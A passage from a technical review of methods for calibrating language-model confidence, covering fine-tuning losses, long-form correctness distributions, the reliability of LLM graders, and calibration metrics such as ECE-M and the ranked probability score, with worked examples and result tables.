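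They trained Mistral 7B in this way on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. On TriviaQA, its precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose from 52.0% to 72.5%. Its recall, the share of all questions it answered correctly, stayed at 52.0%. On PopQA, which asks about individual facts, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but recall fell to 20.5%, so the model withheld many answers it would have got right. Sampling several answers from the original model and abstaining when they disagreed gave similar recall on both datasets, with a precision of 68.5% on TriviaQA and 68.7% on PopQA. The main benefit of the token is that the model has to generate only one answer.

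Training could also fail. Without the cap of one half and the extra penalty, the model learned to predict "I don't know" almost everywhere. Even with these safeguards, the predictions of two small models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, became nearly uniform. The token is also likely to appear at some point in a long text, so the researchers had to ignore it when they tested summarisation.

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, replace the loss entirely. Their paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. For each position in the training text, let P be the probability of the model's most probable token and H the entropy of its whole prediction. The function tanh squeezes H into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is

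- −P × log(tanh H) if the most probable token is wrong
- −(1 − P) × log(1 − tanh H) if it is right

A wrong token with P = 0.8 and H = 0.5 has a loss of 0.62, while a right token with the same values has a loss of 0.12. A vaguer wrong prediction, with P = 0.3 and H = 2, would have a loss of only 0.01. Training therefore sharpens right predictions and flattens wrong ones. As written, the formula uses the reference text only to sort tokens into right and wrong, and never directly raises the probability of the correct token when the model predicts a different one.

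This training did not lower accuracy. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about a passage, Llama-2 7B answered 92.6% correctly after it and 92.5% after standard fine-tuning. The ECE fell from 0.034 to 0.009. On TriviaQA it fell only from 0.241 to 0.209, so the model was still badly calibrated there.

Krishnan and colleagues also report better results than calibration-tuning, but their comparison does not test that method fairly. To detect wrong answers, they scored every model by its token entropy, its perplexity, or the variation between its sampled answers. Calibration-tuning trains only the reply to the uncertainty query, which they did not use in this comparison.

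Both losses count a token as wrong whenever it differs from the reference, even if it begins a good paraphrase, so the model's uncertainty partly reflects wording, especially in longer texts. Krishnan and colleagues had their CoQA model write biographies and tested whether its uncertainty could identify the bad ones. Average token entropy did so with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.57 after standard fine-tuning. They compared each biography with one written by GPT-4, so the test measured agreement with GPT-4 rather than truth.

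### Confidence after the user replies

The reinforcement-learning methods all score the confidence that a model states immediately after answering a single question. In a conversation, the user may then object, add information or ask whether the model is sure. Tan and colleagues mention that stated confidence could be used in such cases to work out whether a user is trying to mislead the model about the facts.

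For that to work, the model would have to give the objection the right weight. Suppose it has a calibrated confidence of 0.7 in its answer, and its users dispute 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection should then lower the odds that the answer is right from 7 to 3 to 7 to 9, a confidence of about 0.44. If users dispute right and wrong answers equally often, the confidence should stay at 0.7. A model that always gives in and a model that never does would both be miscalibrated after the objection, even if their initial confidence was perfectly calibrated.

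None of the rewards described here trains this adjustment, because the training ends before the user can reply, and the adjustment may not appear on its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models without such training changed their confidence in an answer when the same answer moved from the assistant's turn to the user's, although the move adds no evidence about whether the answer is right. Training could in principle apply the same scoring rules after every turn, with the answer held fixed as in Rewarding Doubt. The training conversations would need to include objections to right answers as well as wrong ones, because otherwise the model could learn that an objection means it was wrong.

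## Treating the correctness of a long answer as a distribution

Rewards such as RLCR's need a grader to mark each answer right or wrong, which doesn't suit a long answer that is partly correct. A single confidence score is also ambiguous for such an answer. Suppose an answer contains ten statements about a medicine's side effects and has a confidence score of 70%. The score could mean a 70% chance that all ten statements are true, or certainty that seven of the ten are true.

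If there is a 70% chance that all ten statements in an answer are true, the reader can probably rely on the answer, but otherwise between one and ten of them could be false. If the model is instead sure that exactly seven are true, the reader knows that three are false and has to find out which.

In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) remove the ambiguity by giving a probability to every level of correctness. If there is a 70% chance that an answer is completely correct, the top level gets a probability of 0.7 and the lower levels share the remaining 0.3. If it is certain that 70% of the answer is correct, the 0.7 level gets a probability of 1.

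### Two distributions over the same levels

The levels come from grades of 0 to 5, divided by 5, so they are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues use whole grades because people tend to judge more accurately on a scale with a few steps than with arbitrary percentages. For each answer there are two distributions over these levels:

- The *correctness distribution* P_T(s) is the probability that the grader puts the answer at level s.
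- The *confidence distribution* P_C(s) is the probability that the model gives to its answer being at level s.

A short answer is the special case with only two levels, 0 and 1, where P_C(1) is the ordinary confidence. The average of a distribution, Σ s × P(s), is a single number, but it loses information. An answer equally likely to be at 0.2 or 1 has the same average as one certain to be at 0.6.

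Partial correctness and disagreement among graders are separate reasons to treat correctness as a distribution. Partial correctness requires only a scale with more than two levels. If every grader gives an answer 0.8, its correctness distribution is a single point. Disagreement requires a spread across levels, even if the only possible verdicts are right and wrong. If three of five graders accept an answer, its correctness distribution has probability 0.6 at level 1 (right) and 0.4 at level 0 (wrong).

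The model's own uncertainty can also spread out the confidence distribution. Suppose a model gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.7 at level 1 and 0.3 at level 0.8, and the graders unanimously place seven of the answers at level 1 and three at 0.8. The model is calibrated, and its ECE-M, which measures the error at each level separately, is zero. Yet the two distributions don't match for any single answer, because the graders' distribution puts all its probability on one level while the model's splits it between two.

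### How to grade a long answer

Huang and colleagues used four tasks. ASQA contains factual questions whose answers depend on how the reader interprets them. ELI5 contains questions from Reddit that ask for simple explanations. The other two tasks were summarizing news articles and answering QAMPARI questions, which have lists as answers.

GPT-4 graded the answers for all the tasks except the lists. Its prompt contained a scoring guide. For ASQA and ELI5, the prompt also contained graded examples and a reference answer, which GPT-4 was not to treat as the only correct one. It graded each ASQA and ELI5 answer three times, and the share of grades at each level formed the correctness distribution. It graded the news summaries only once, because nearly all of them scored around 0.8.

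The levels measure a mixture of accuracy, relevance and clarity rather than the share of true statements, so an answer that is "80% correct" on this scale has scored four out of five on that mixture. In the ASQA guide, an answer with about half of its facts right gets a 2, which becomes 0.4. The top grade for ELI5 requires an explanation to be captivating and memorable as well as accurate.

For the lists, a program computed an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the listed items that are right) with recall (the share of the right items that are listed). Five right items counted as full recall. One question asked for the cities and municipalities of Basilan, a province of the Philippines. The model named seven places, and five matched the answer key exactly, so the score was

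F1 = 2 × (5/7 × 1) / (5/7 + 1) = 0.83

which rounds to 0.8. The program rejected "Isabela" because the key says "Isabela City". If it had accepted the name, the score would have been 0.92, which rounds to 1.

Three people graded 75 answers from each of ASQA and ELI5 so that GPT-4's grades could be compared with human grades. On ASQA, the correlation with the average human grade was 0.762 for GPT-4 and 0.478 for a program that looked for the reference's short answers word for word. On ELI5, the correlations were 0.715 for GPT-4 and 0.429 for a metric that checks whether the answer contains the reference's main claims.

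This comparison supports the average of GPT-4's grades, but not their spread. With three grades, the estimated probability of each level can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If GPT-4 would choose a level half the time, that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29. The three grades also came from one model with one prompt. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same grader could reach different verdicts when the prompt changed, while its sampling temperature had relatively little effect. Repeating one prompt therefore misses the larger variation between prompts.

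Huang and colleagues acknowledge that model graders tend to favour longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of news summaries and chose the longer one in about 74% of the decided pairs. But longer summaries may also contain more of the important points. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of content by adding filler to some answers and cutting real content from others. Three of the five graders preferred the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All five could usually recognise the more complete answer.

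The bias also depends on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for each of 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, but cautions that this may not hold for other tasks or scoring guides.

Length bias in grading is most harmful when the confidence method shares it. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that random grading errors only make differences between confidence methods harder to see, while errors with a shared cause favour some methods over others. For example, the probability of a sequence falls as the answer gets longer. If the grader also marks long answers down, this probability will seem better at detecting wrong answers than it is, because it is partly detecting long ones. Model graders were less biased by length than word-overlap metrics, and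 their verdicts were closest to those of human graders. But Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and to supply the confidence, because its mistakes would then affect both the grades and the confidence scores.

### Continuous self-evaluation

One way to get the confidence distribution is to have the model grade its own answer repeatedly. Huang and colleagues call this *continuous self-evaluation*. The model gets almost the same prompt as the grader, but without the reference answer. It grades the answer N times, and

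P_C(s) = (number of grades at level s) / N

Huang and colleagues used ten grades per answer. As an invented example, take the question "When did Alaska become part of the United States?" and this answer:

"The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 for $7.2 million. It became the 49th state in 1960."

The answer gives the wrong year for Alaska's statehood, which came in 1959, but is otherwise correct. The grader, which sees the reference answer, scores it 4, 3 and 4 out of 5, so the correctness distribution has 0.67 at level 0.8 and 0.33 at level 0.6. The model, which has no reference, scores it 5 six times, 4 three times and 3 once, so its confidence distribution has 0.6 at level 1, 0.3 at 0.8 and 0.1 at 0.6. The model gives full marks in six of ten ratings despite the error, and its average of 0.90 is well above the grader's 0.73.

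Under the prompt, the model should give its score before its explanation. If it does, each of the ten grades is a random draw from its next-token probabilities, and ten draws only approximate what a single pass could give directly. Huang and colleagues prefer sampling because earlier research found that it better reflects the model's internal distribution.

The draws also depend on the sampling temperature. Suppose grades 5, 4 and 3 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature raises the stated chance of a fully correct answer by 18 percentage points without changing the model's knowledge of Alaska.

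Asking for the explanation first would change the spread too. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the standard deviation of graders' score probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o scored single responses from the RewardBench dataset, the standard deviation was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after one. Once the model has written an argument, the score mostly follows from it. A narrow distribution after reasoning may therefore occur because the model has committed to one line of argument rather than because its belief is well founded.

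A deeper problem is that the prompt elicits a grade rather than a forecast. A model that assigns substantial probability to both "all correct" and "mostly wrong" could reasonably give a 3 every time as a compromise. Its confidence distribution would then be a single point at 0.6, whereas a forecast that reflected its uncertainty would have two peaks. Nothing in the procedure encourages the model to give each grade in proportion to the probability it assigns to that grade. Training with a proper scoring rule would, but continuous self-evaluation involves no training.

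Some of the variation is plain inconsistency. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models grade the same texts three times with the same prompt. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. When the models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench, where the models compared two conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A majority vote over the three runs was slightly more accurate than a single run, so repetition removes some noise.

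Repeating the same request cannot remove errors that occur every time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. But 50 identical requests to one model would not reveal two other problems. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the tested cases, and the two models' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the pairs.

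Self-grades are also likely to be too high. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), graders without a reference gave the better of two responses a score above 8 out of 10 in most cases, and the worse response scored only slightly lower. A model's preference for its own output may raise its self-grades further. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave its own answers an average score of 0.882, while other models gave the same answers 0.786. For GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 0.907 and 0.856.

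General leniency may explain part of these gaps, since GPT-4o-mini passed nearly half of the answers that had failed by consensus. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also points out that many earlier measurements did not separate self-preference from answer quality, because a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer to a weaker model's. Still, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when graders followed a detailed scoring guide. On medical and programming tasks, it grew with the length of the answer, which is a problem for a method intended for long answers.

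Huang and colleagues' prompt avoids one source of overconfidence by describing the text as a student's answer. This is similar to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy of moving the answer into the user's turn.

### Pairwise self-consistency

The other way to get a confidence distribution is to compare the answer with other answers to the same question. In *pairwise self-consistency*, Huang and colleagues sample ten answers and treat the first as the main answer. They measure its similarity to each of the other nine and round each result to the nearest level. P_C(s) is the share of these comparisons that round to s.

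They propose four measures of similarity. Suppose another sample about Alaska reads, "The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, and it became the 49th state in 1959."

| Comparison | Procedure | Possible result for this sample | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | A second model grades the similarity from 0 to 5 | 4 out of 5, so 0.8 | ELI5 |
| Sentence | A second model checks whether each sentence has a counterpart in the sample | 1 of 2 if it notices the different year, otherwise 2 of 2 | News summaries |
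| Claim | A classifier finds the factual claims, and a second model looks for each one in the sample | 3 of 5, because the price is missing and the year differs | ASQA |
| Named entity | A program finds names and checks which also appear in the sample | 3 of 3 (United States, Alaska, Russia) | QAMPARI |

Matching names works for lists, where the names are the answer, but here it misses the mistake. Comparing sentences is less precise than comparing claims, because a sentence can contain several facts or none. Comparing whole texts also takes format and organisation into account, so two answers with the same facts may not get full marks.

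Suppose the claim method splits the main answer into five claims: that Alaska was bought from Russia, the year of the purchase, the price, that Alaska was the 49th state, and the year of statehood. Two of the nine samples repeat all five claims, including the wrong year. Four give the right year and support the other four claims. Three give the right year but omit the price. The table compares the resulting distribution with those of the grader and the self-evaluation.

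| Level | Grader, with reference | Self-evaluation | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Self-consistency does better here because the model usually gives the right year and happened to get it wrong in the main answer. The method uses each of the other samples in place of the missing reference answer, which works only if those samples tend to be right where the main answer is wrong.

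Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model was highly confident in a wrong answer. Asked for notable mailing-list software, the model listed ten marketing services, such as Mailchimp. Its other sampled answers named nearly the same services, so its average confidence was 97.8%. None of the ten was on the answer key, which lists programs such as GNU Mailman.

Errors that a model repeats in every sample do not disappear as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 further answers to each short question that a model had answered wrongly. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more that were the same in every sample. A detector based on agreement between samples had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 when all the errors were repeated, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied. Much of this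 failure follows from selecting errors that appear in every sample, since they look as consistent as any right answer can.

Asking the model whether its answer was true worked better on the repeated errors, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.75, so self-evaluation can catch some mistakes that self-consistency cannot. The two methods can disagree because a model's probability of writing an answer differs from its probability of accepting that answer when checking it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses this gap to improve confidence scores. Samples from a different model might also help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error every time.

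Low agreement between samples can also be misleading. When asked for the towns of Tarlac, another Philippine province, the model correctly listed ten. The other samples listed fewer towns or different ones, so the similarities were as low as 30% and the average confidence was 51.1%. Because similarity is the share of the main answer's content that appears in the other sample, a thorough answer gets a lower confidence score when the others are brief.

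Agreement between samples is best understood as a measure of stability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates confidence in a specific answer from uncertainty, meaning how stable the model's beliefs are across possible answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) likewise conclude that common techniques for detecting false answers detect consistency, not correctness. Pairwise self-consistency uses stability to estimate correctness, and the quality of the estimate depends on how often the model's errors vary between samples.

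### Whether there is a distribution to match

Both methods need a correctness distribution as a target, and Huang and colleagues say they assume one exists. Their human graders agreed less on the explanations in ELI5 than on the factual answers in ASQA, which they take as evidence that the correctness of a long answer should be treated as a distribution. But people's grades can differ for several reasons, and some of those differences are not worth reproducing.

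Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three reasons that grades differ: real differences in interpretation, careless mistakes, and having to choose one option when several seem reasonable. Suppose every grader thinks that 3 and 4 would both be fair grades for an explanation, and half of them pick each. The grades look like an even split of opinion, although everyone agrees. Letting graders select every option they find reasonable would reveal the agreement. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as graders of toxic comments, the usual validation procedure selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one their own procedure selected.

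How much graders disagree varies greatly between tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so a single grade per response was a reasonable target. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement in software engineering. Six people rated how well messages described changes to a program, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. Across three datasets, more than a third of the items lacked high agreement on every criterion.

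He and colleagues also tested newer models as graders. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the graders in the original studies, which included GPT-4. Those original graders agreed with the panel's median less well than one human rater agreed with the median of the others. On disputed items, a model could appear to outperform the humans, but so could a human put in the model's place, so the apparent advantage came at least partly from how the items were selected.

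A correctness distribution also depends on which group of people judges the answers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 for three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 for five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so their ratings were not just noise, and the experts predicted them no better than the model did. A model calibrated to one group could be badly calibrated to the other.

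Repeated grades from a language model don't reproduce the distribution of human grades by themselves. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared the score probabilities of Qwen2.5 7B with individual human ratings on 14 datasets. The average distance between them, measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.565 out of a maximum of 0.83. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.476, and the best method that adjusts only the output probabilities reduced it to 0.377. The paper's own method, which adds a learned correction to the model's internal state, reached 0.352. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) instead trains the grader's weights to match human ratings. Lyu and colleagues reproduced this approach and found an even smaller distance, but it requires training many more parameters.

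For ordered grades, Lyu and colleagues train on the *ranked probability score*, a proper scoring rule that accounts for the distance between levels. For each level except the top one, it squares the difference between the forecast probability of a grade at or below that level and the outcome (1 if the actual grade was at or below it, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. If a person gives a 4, a forecast that put all its probability on 3 gets a penalty of 1, and one that put it all on 0 gets a penalty of 4. The logarithmic score would give both the same penalty. However, this training needs several human ratings for each item, and three grades from GPT-4 cannot replace them.

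Where the facts are clear-cut, researchers can avoid graders. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks with long answers made up of small units whose correctness the researchers know in advance. They can therefore also track calibration through an answer. When confidence came from average token probabilities, the ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end, which a single distribution for the whole answer would not show.

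## Measuring whether the two distributions agree

Huang and colleagues compare the grader's correctness distribution with the model's confidence distribution using ECE-M, a correlation, and a score for selective answering. Which model or method comes out best often depends on the measure, and a model can get a perfect ECE-M even if its confidence gives no information about how correct individual answers are. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that calibration for open-ended answers still has no agreed definition.

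### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a grader grades each of ten answers as 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly correct) or 1 (correct). The model makes one forecast for answers 1 to 5 and a more pessimistic one for answers 6 to 10.

| Answers | P_C(0) | P_C(0.5) | P_C(1) | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |

Each answer has only one grade, so its correctness distribution P_T puts a probability of 1 on that grade.

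*ECE-M* treats each level as a separate yes-or-no forecast. For level s, it sorts the answers into bins by P_C(s) and measures the gap in each bin between the model's average probability and the grader's:

ECE(s) = Σ (n_b / n) × |average P_C(s) in bin b − average P_T(s) in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The errors for the levels are then averaged, weighted by how often each level occurs:

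ECE-M = Σ f_s × ECE(s)

where f_s is the average of P_T(s) over all the answers. In the example, the frequencies are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The model gives level 1 a probability of 0.8 for answers 1 to 5, and 60% of them are at that level. It gives level 1 a probability of 0.2 for answers 6 to 10, and none of them are. Both gaps are 0.2, so ECE(1) is 0.2. Levels 0 and 0.5 each have one gap of 0.2 and one of zero, so their errors are 0.1. Then

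ECE-M = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13

The *correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the averages of the model's and the grader's distributions, where each average is Σ s × P(s). The model's average is 0.9 for answers 1 to 5 and 0.4 for answers 6 to 10. The grades average 0.8 and 0.2 in these two groups, and the correlation across the ten answers is 0.77. Like the AUROC, the correlation doesn't depend on the absolute level of confidence. If the model's averages were 0.5 and 0.1 instead, it would still be 0.77.

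*Selective F1* measures how well a model chooses which questions to answer. It has two thresholds: τ_s is how good an answer has to be, and τ_c is how sure the model has to be that its answer is that good. The model answers if

Σ P_C(s) over all levels s ≥ τ_s is at least τ_c

Precision is the share of selected answers whose average grade is at least τ_s. Recall is the share of all answers with an average grade of at least τ_s that the model selects. Selective F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

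With τ_s = 1 and τ_c = 0.5, the model selects answers 1 to 5. These include all three fully correct answers, so precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and selective F1 is 0.75. If τ_c is 0, the model selects every answer, so precision falls to 0.3 and selective F1 to 0.46.

Huang and colleagues set τ_s at the next level above the best model's average score, so τ_s was 0.4 for the list questions in QAMPARI and 0.8 for the other three tasks. They chose the τ_c that gave the highest selective F1 on separate development data. Selective F1 depends heavily on this choice. Llama-2 13B's selective F1 on the factual questions in ASQA was 3.6% in an earlier version of their paper and 47.5% in the final version, with the same confidence method and the same correlation, probably because the final version used a better τ_c.

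The two thresholds also apply to the distributions differently. The model's choice depends on the probability that an answer reaches τ_s, but the answer counts as good only if its average grade reaches τ_s. An answer with grades of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 averages 0.73, so it fails at τ_s = 0.8 even though two of its three grades pass.

### How an uninformative forecast can get a good ECE-M

Suppose the model forecasts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for each of the ten answers. These are the frequencies of the grades, and each level has only one bin, so ECE-M is zero. But the expected score is the same for every answer, so the model can't rank the answers and the correlation is undefined. Ordinary ECE has the same weakness.

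*Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar failure for class-wise ECE, an established measure that also checks each class separately. If the classes are equally common, raising the temperature until every class has nearly the same probability gives an almost perfect class-wise ECE without changing which class the classifier picks.

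Even a forecast that is plainly wrong can get a moderate ECE-M. Suppose a model puts all its probability on level 0. The error for level 0 is then 1 − f₀, and the error for every other level is f_s, because the model gives that level no probability. With the weights,

ECE-M = f₀(1 − f₀) + Σ f_s² over the other levels

which is 0.46 for the ten answers.

One of Huang and colleagues' baselines does almost exactly this. It uses the probability of the whole text as the confidence. This is close to zero for a long answer, so the baseline usually puts its probability on the lowest level. Its ECE-M was 28.2% on ASQA and 77.2% on news summaries. The correlation was close to zero on ASQA and slightly negative on the summaries, so the forecasts didn't help tell better answers from worse ones on either task.

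The baseline looks much better on ASQA only because the grades there vary more. If few answers are at level 0, ECE-M is roughly the sum of the squared frequencies of the levels. When grades are spread evenly over three or four levels, this sum is between 25% and 33%, so 28.2% is unsurprising for ASQA. A sum of 77.2% requires about 87% of the answers to be at one level, and nearly all the news summaries did score around 0.8.

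By the same estimate, a model that put all its probability on 0.8 for every news summary would have an ECE-M of at most about 13%. Continuous self-evaluation, in which the model repeatedly grades its own answer, had an ECE-M of 15.2%, so a constant guess would probably have done at least as well.

The weights make this problem worse. Confidence of 100% in a level that never occurs doesn't directly increase ECE-M, because that level has a weight of zero. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines class-wise ECE as a plain average over the classes. With six levels and no answers at level 0, this version would give the text-probability baseline the same error of 33% on both tasks. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) also weights the classes equally, but suggests that it may seem more natural to give rarer classes more weight, whereas ECE-M gives them less. If a strong model's answers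 are completely wrong only 2% of the time, failing to predict those cases barely affects its ECE-M, although they may be the ones its users most need to know about.

ECE-M also doesn't account for the distance between levels. If every answer scores 1, a model that always predicts 0.8 and one that always predicts 0 both have an ECE-M of 100%.

ECE-M checks the levels one at a time, so mistakes in different forecasts can cancel out. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) distinguishes class-wise calibration from joint calibration, which requires all the probabilities in a forecast to be right together. This invented example has three equally large groups of answers.

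| Group | Forecast for 0, 0.5 and 1 | Actual share at 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| B | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |

Groups A and B share a bin for level 0, because the model gives that level a probability of 0.4 in both. The actual shares are 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, which average 0.4, so the bin has no error. The same happens at the other levels, so ECE-M is zero even though the forecast is wrong for every group. The predicted average score is even higher for C than for B (0.6 against 0.5), when the actual averages are 0.5 for C and 0.7 for B.

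### What a ranked probability score would add

The ranked probability score (RPS), which Lyu and colleagues used to train graders, avoids several of these problems. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, divides it by the number of levels minus one, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

RPS = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (F_C(k) − F_T(k))²

K is the number of levels. F_C(k) is the model's probability of a grade at or below level k, and F_T(k) is 1 if the actual grade is at or below level k and 0 if not. The sum leaves out the top level. With only two levels, the RPS is the Brier score.

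For answers 1 to 5, the model's cumulative probabilities at levels 0 and 0.5 are 0 and 0.2. If the grade is 1, F_T is 0 at both levels, and the penalty is (0² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.02. If the grade is 0.5, F_T is 0 at level 0 and 1 at level 0.5, and the penalty is (0² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.32. The table compares the average penalty over all ten answers with the results of three constant forecasts.

| Forecast | ECE-M | RPS |
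|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Overall frequencies every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Always 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The RPS ranks the model's own forecasts above the overall frequencies because the model's forecasts contain some information about individual answers. It also separates the two worst forecasts more clearly than ECE-M does, since a constant forecast of 0.5 is never off by more than half the scale.

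The earlier version of Huang and colleagues' paper took account of distance by using *Wasserstein similarity* instead of ECE-M. This measure is based on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute gaps between their cumulative probabilities, multiplied by the spacing of the levels. But if each answer has a single grade, this distance isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0.5. An honest forecast has an average distance of 0.24, while a forecast that it is certain to score 1 has a lower average of 0.20. Under the RPS, the honest forecast does better, with 0.12 against 0.20.

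Galdran shows that the RPS can give a better (lower) score to a symmetrical forecast than to one that gives the correct level more probability. If the middle of three levels is correct, a forecast of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 has an RPS of 0.09, while 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 has 0.1025. Galdran proposes averaging the absolute gaps and then squaring the result. This reverses the ranking, but the new score is no longer proper. If the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a forecast that reports them has an average penalty of 0.186, while one that is certain of the middle level has a lower penalty of 0.15.

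*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the RPS in football and notes that different proper scores often rank imperfect forecasts differently. The RPS also combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so it can't replace a separate measure of each. But Huang and colleagues' distributions already contain everything needed to compute the RPS.

### Results for five models in 2024

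Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 13B and 70B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 questions from each of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, and on summarising 100 news articles. The results are from 2024, and these models are now far behind the best. Model developers publish little that could update the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

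Each cell of the table gives the ECE-M, the correlation and the selective F1, all in percent and averaged over the five models. Lower is better for ECE-M, and higher is better for the other two measures.

| Task | Probability of the text | Continuous self-evaluation | Pairwise self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 28.2 / 0.7 / 0.0 | 29.0 / 16.3 / 58.5 | 18.3 / 46.8 / 61.6 |
| QAMPARI | 27.4 / 10.9 / 8.0 | 42.8 / 21.9 / 33.4 | 26.2 / 39.1 / 44.0 |
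| ELI5 | 29.6 / −11.9 / 0.0 | 31.2 / 26.9 / 48.2 | 24.9 / 24.9 / 46.2 |
| News summaries | 77.2 / −7.5 / 0.0 | 15.2 / 19.2 / 92.0 | 64.5 / 15.5 / 90.0 |

Self-consistency was clearly better on the two factual tasks, ASQA and QAMPARI. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier to measure when answers consist of facts. On ELI5, self-consistency had the better ECE-M, while self-evaluation did slightly better on the other two measures. Self-evaluation did best on the news summaries, although its lead in correlation was small for a test of only 100 articles.

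Self-evaluation had a worse ECE-M than the text-probability baseline on all three question-answering tasks, even though the baseline contains almost no useful information. A developer who looked only at ECE-M would choose the baseline. The correlations are a better guide here, and self-evaluation had better correlations on all three tasks.

High selective F1 scores can be misleading too. If a share g of all answers is good enough, a model that answers everything scores 2g/(1 + g). For the news summaries, where g was probably about 0.87, this is 93%, so scores of 90% to 92% are no evidence that a model is good at choosing which questions to answer. The baseline's scores of 0.0 also depend on how Huang and colleagues searched for τ_c. A threshold of zero would have made the baseline answer everything and given it a positive score, so the search can't have included zero.

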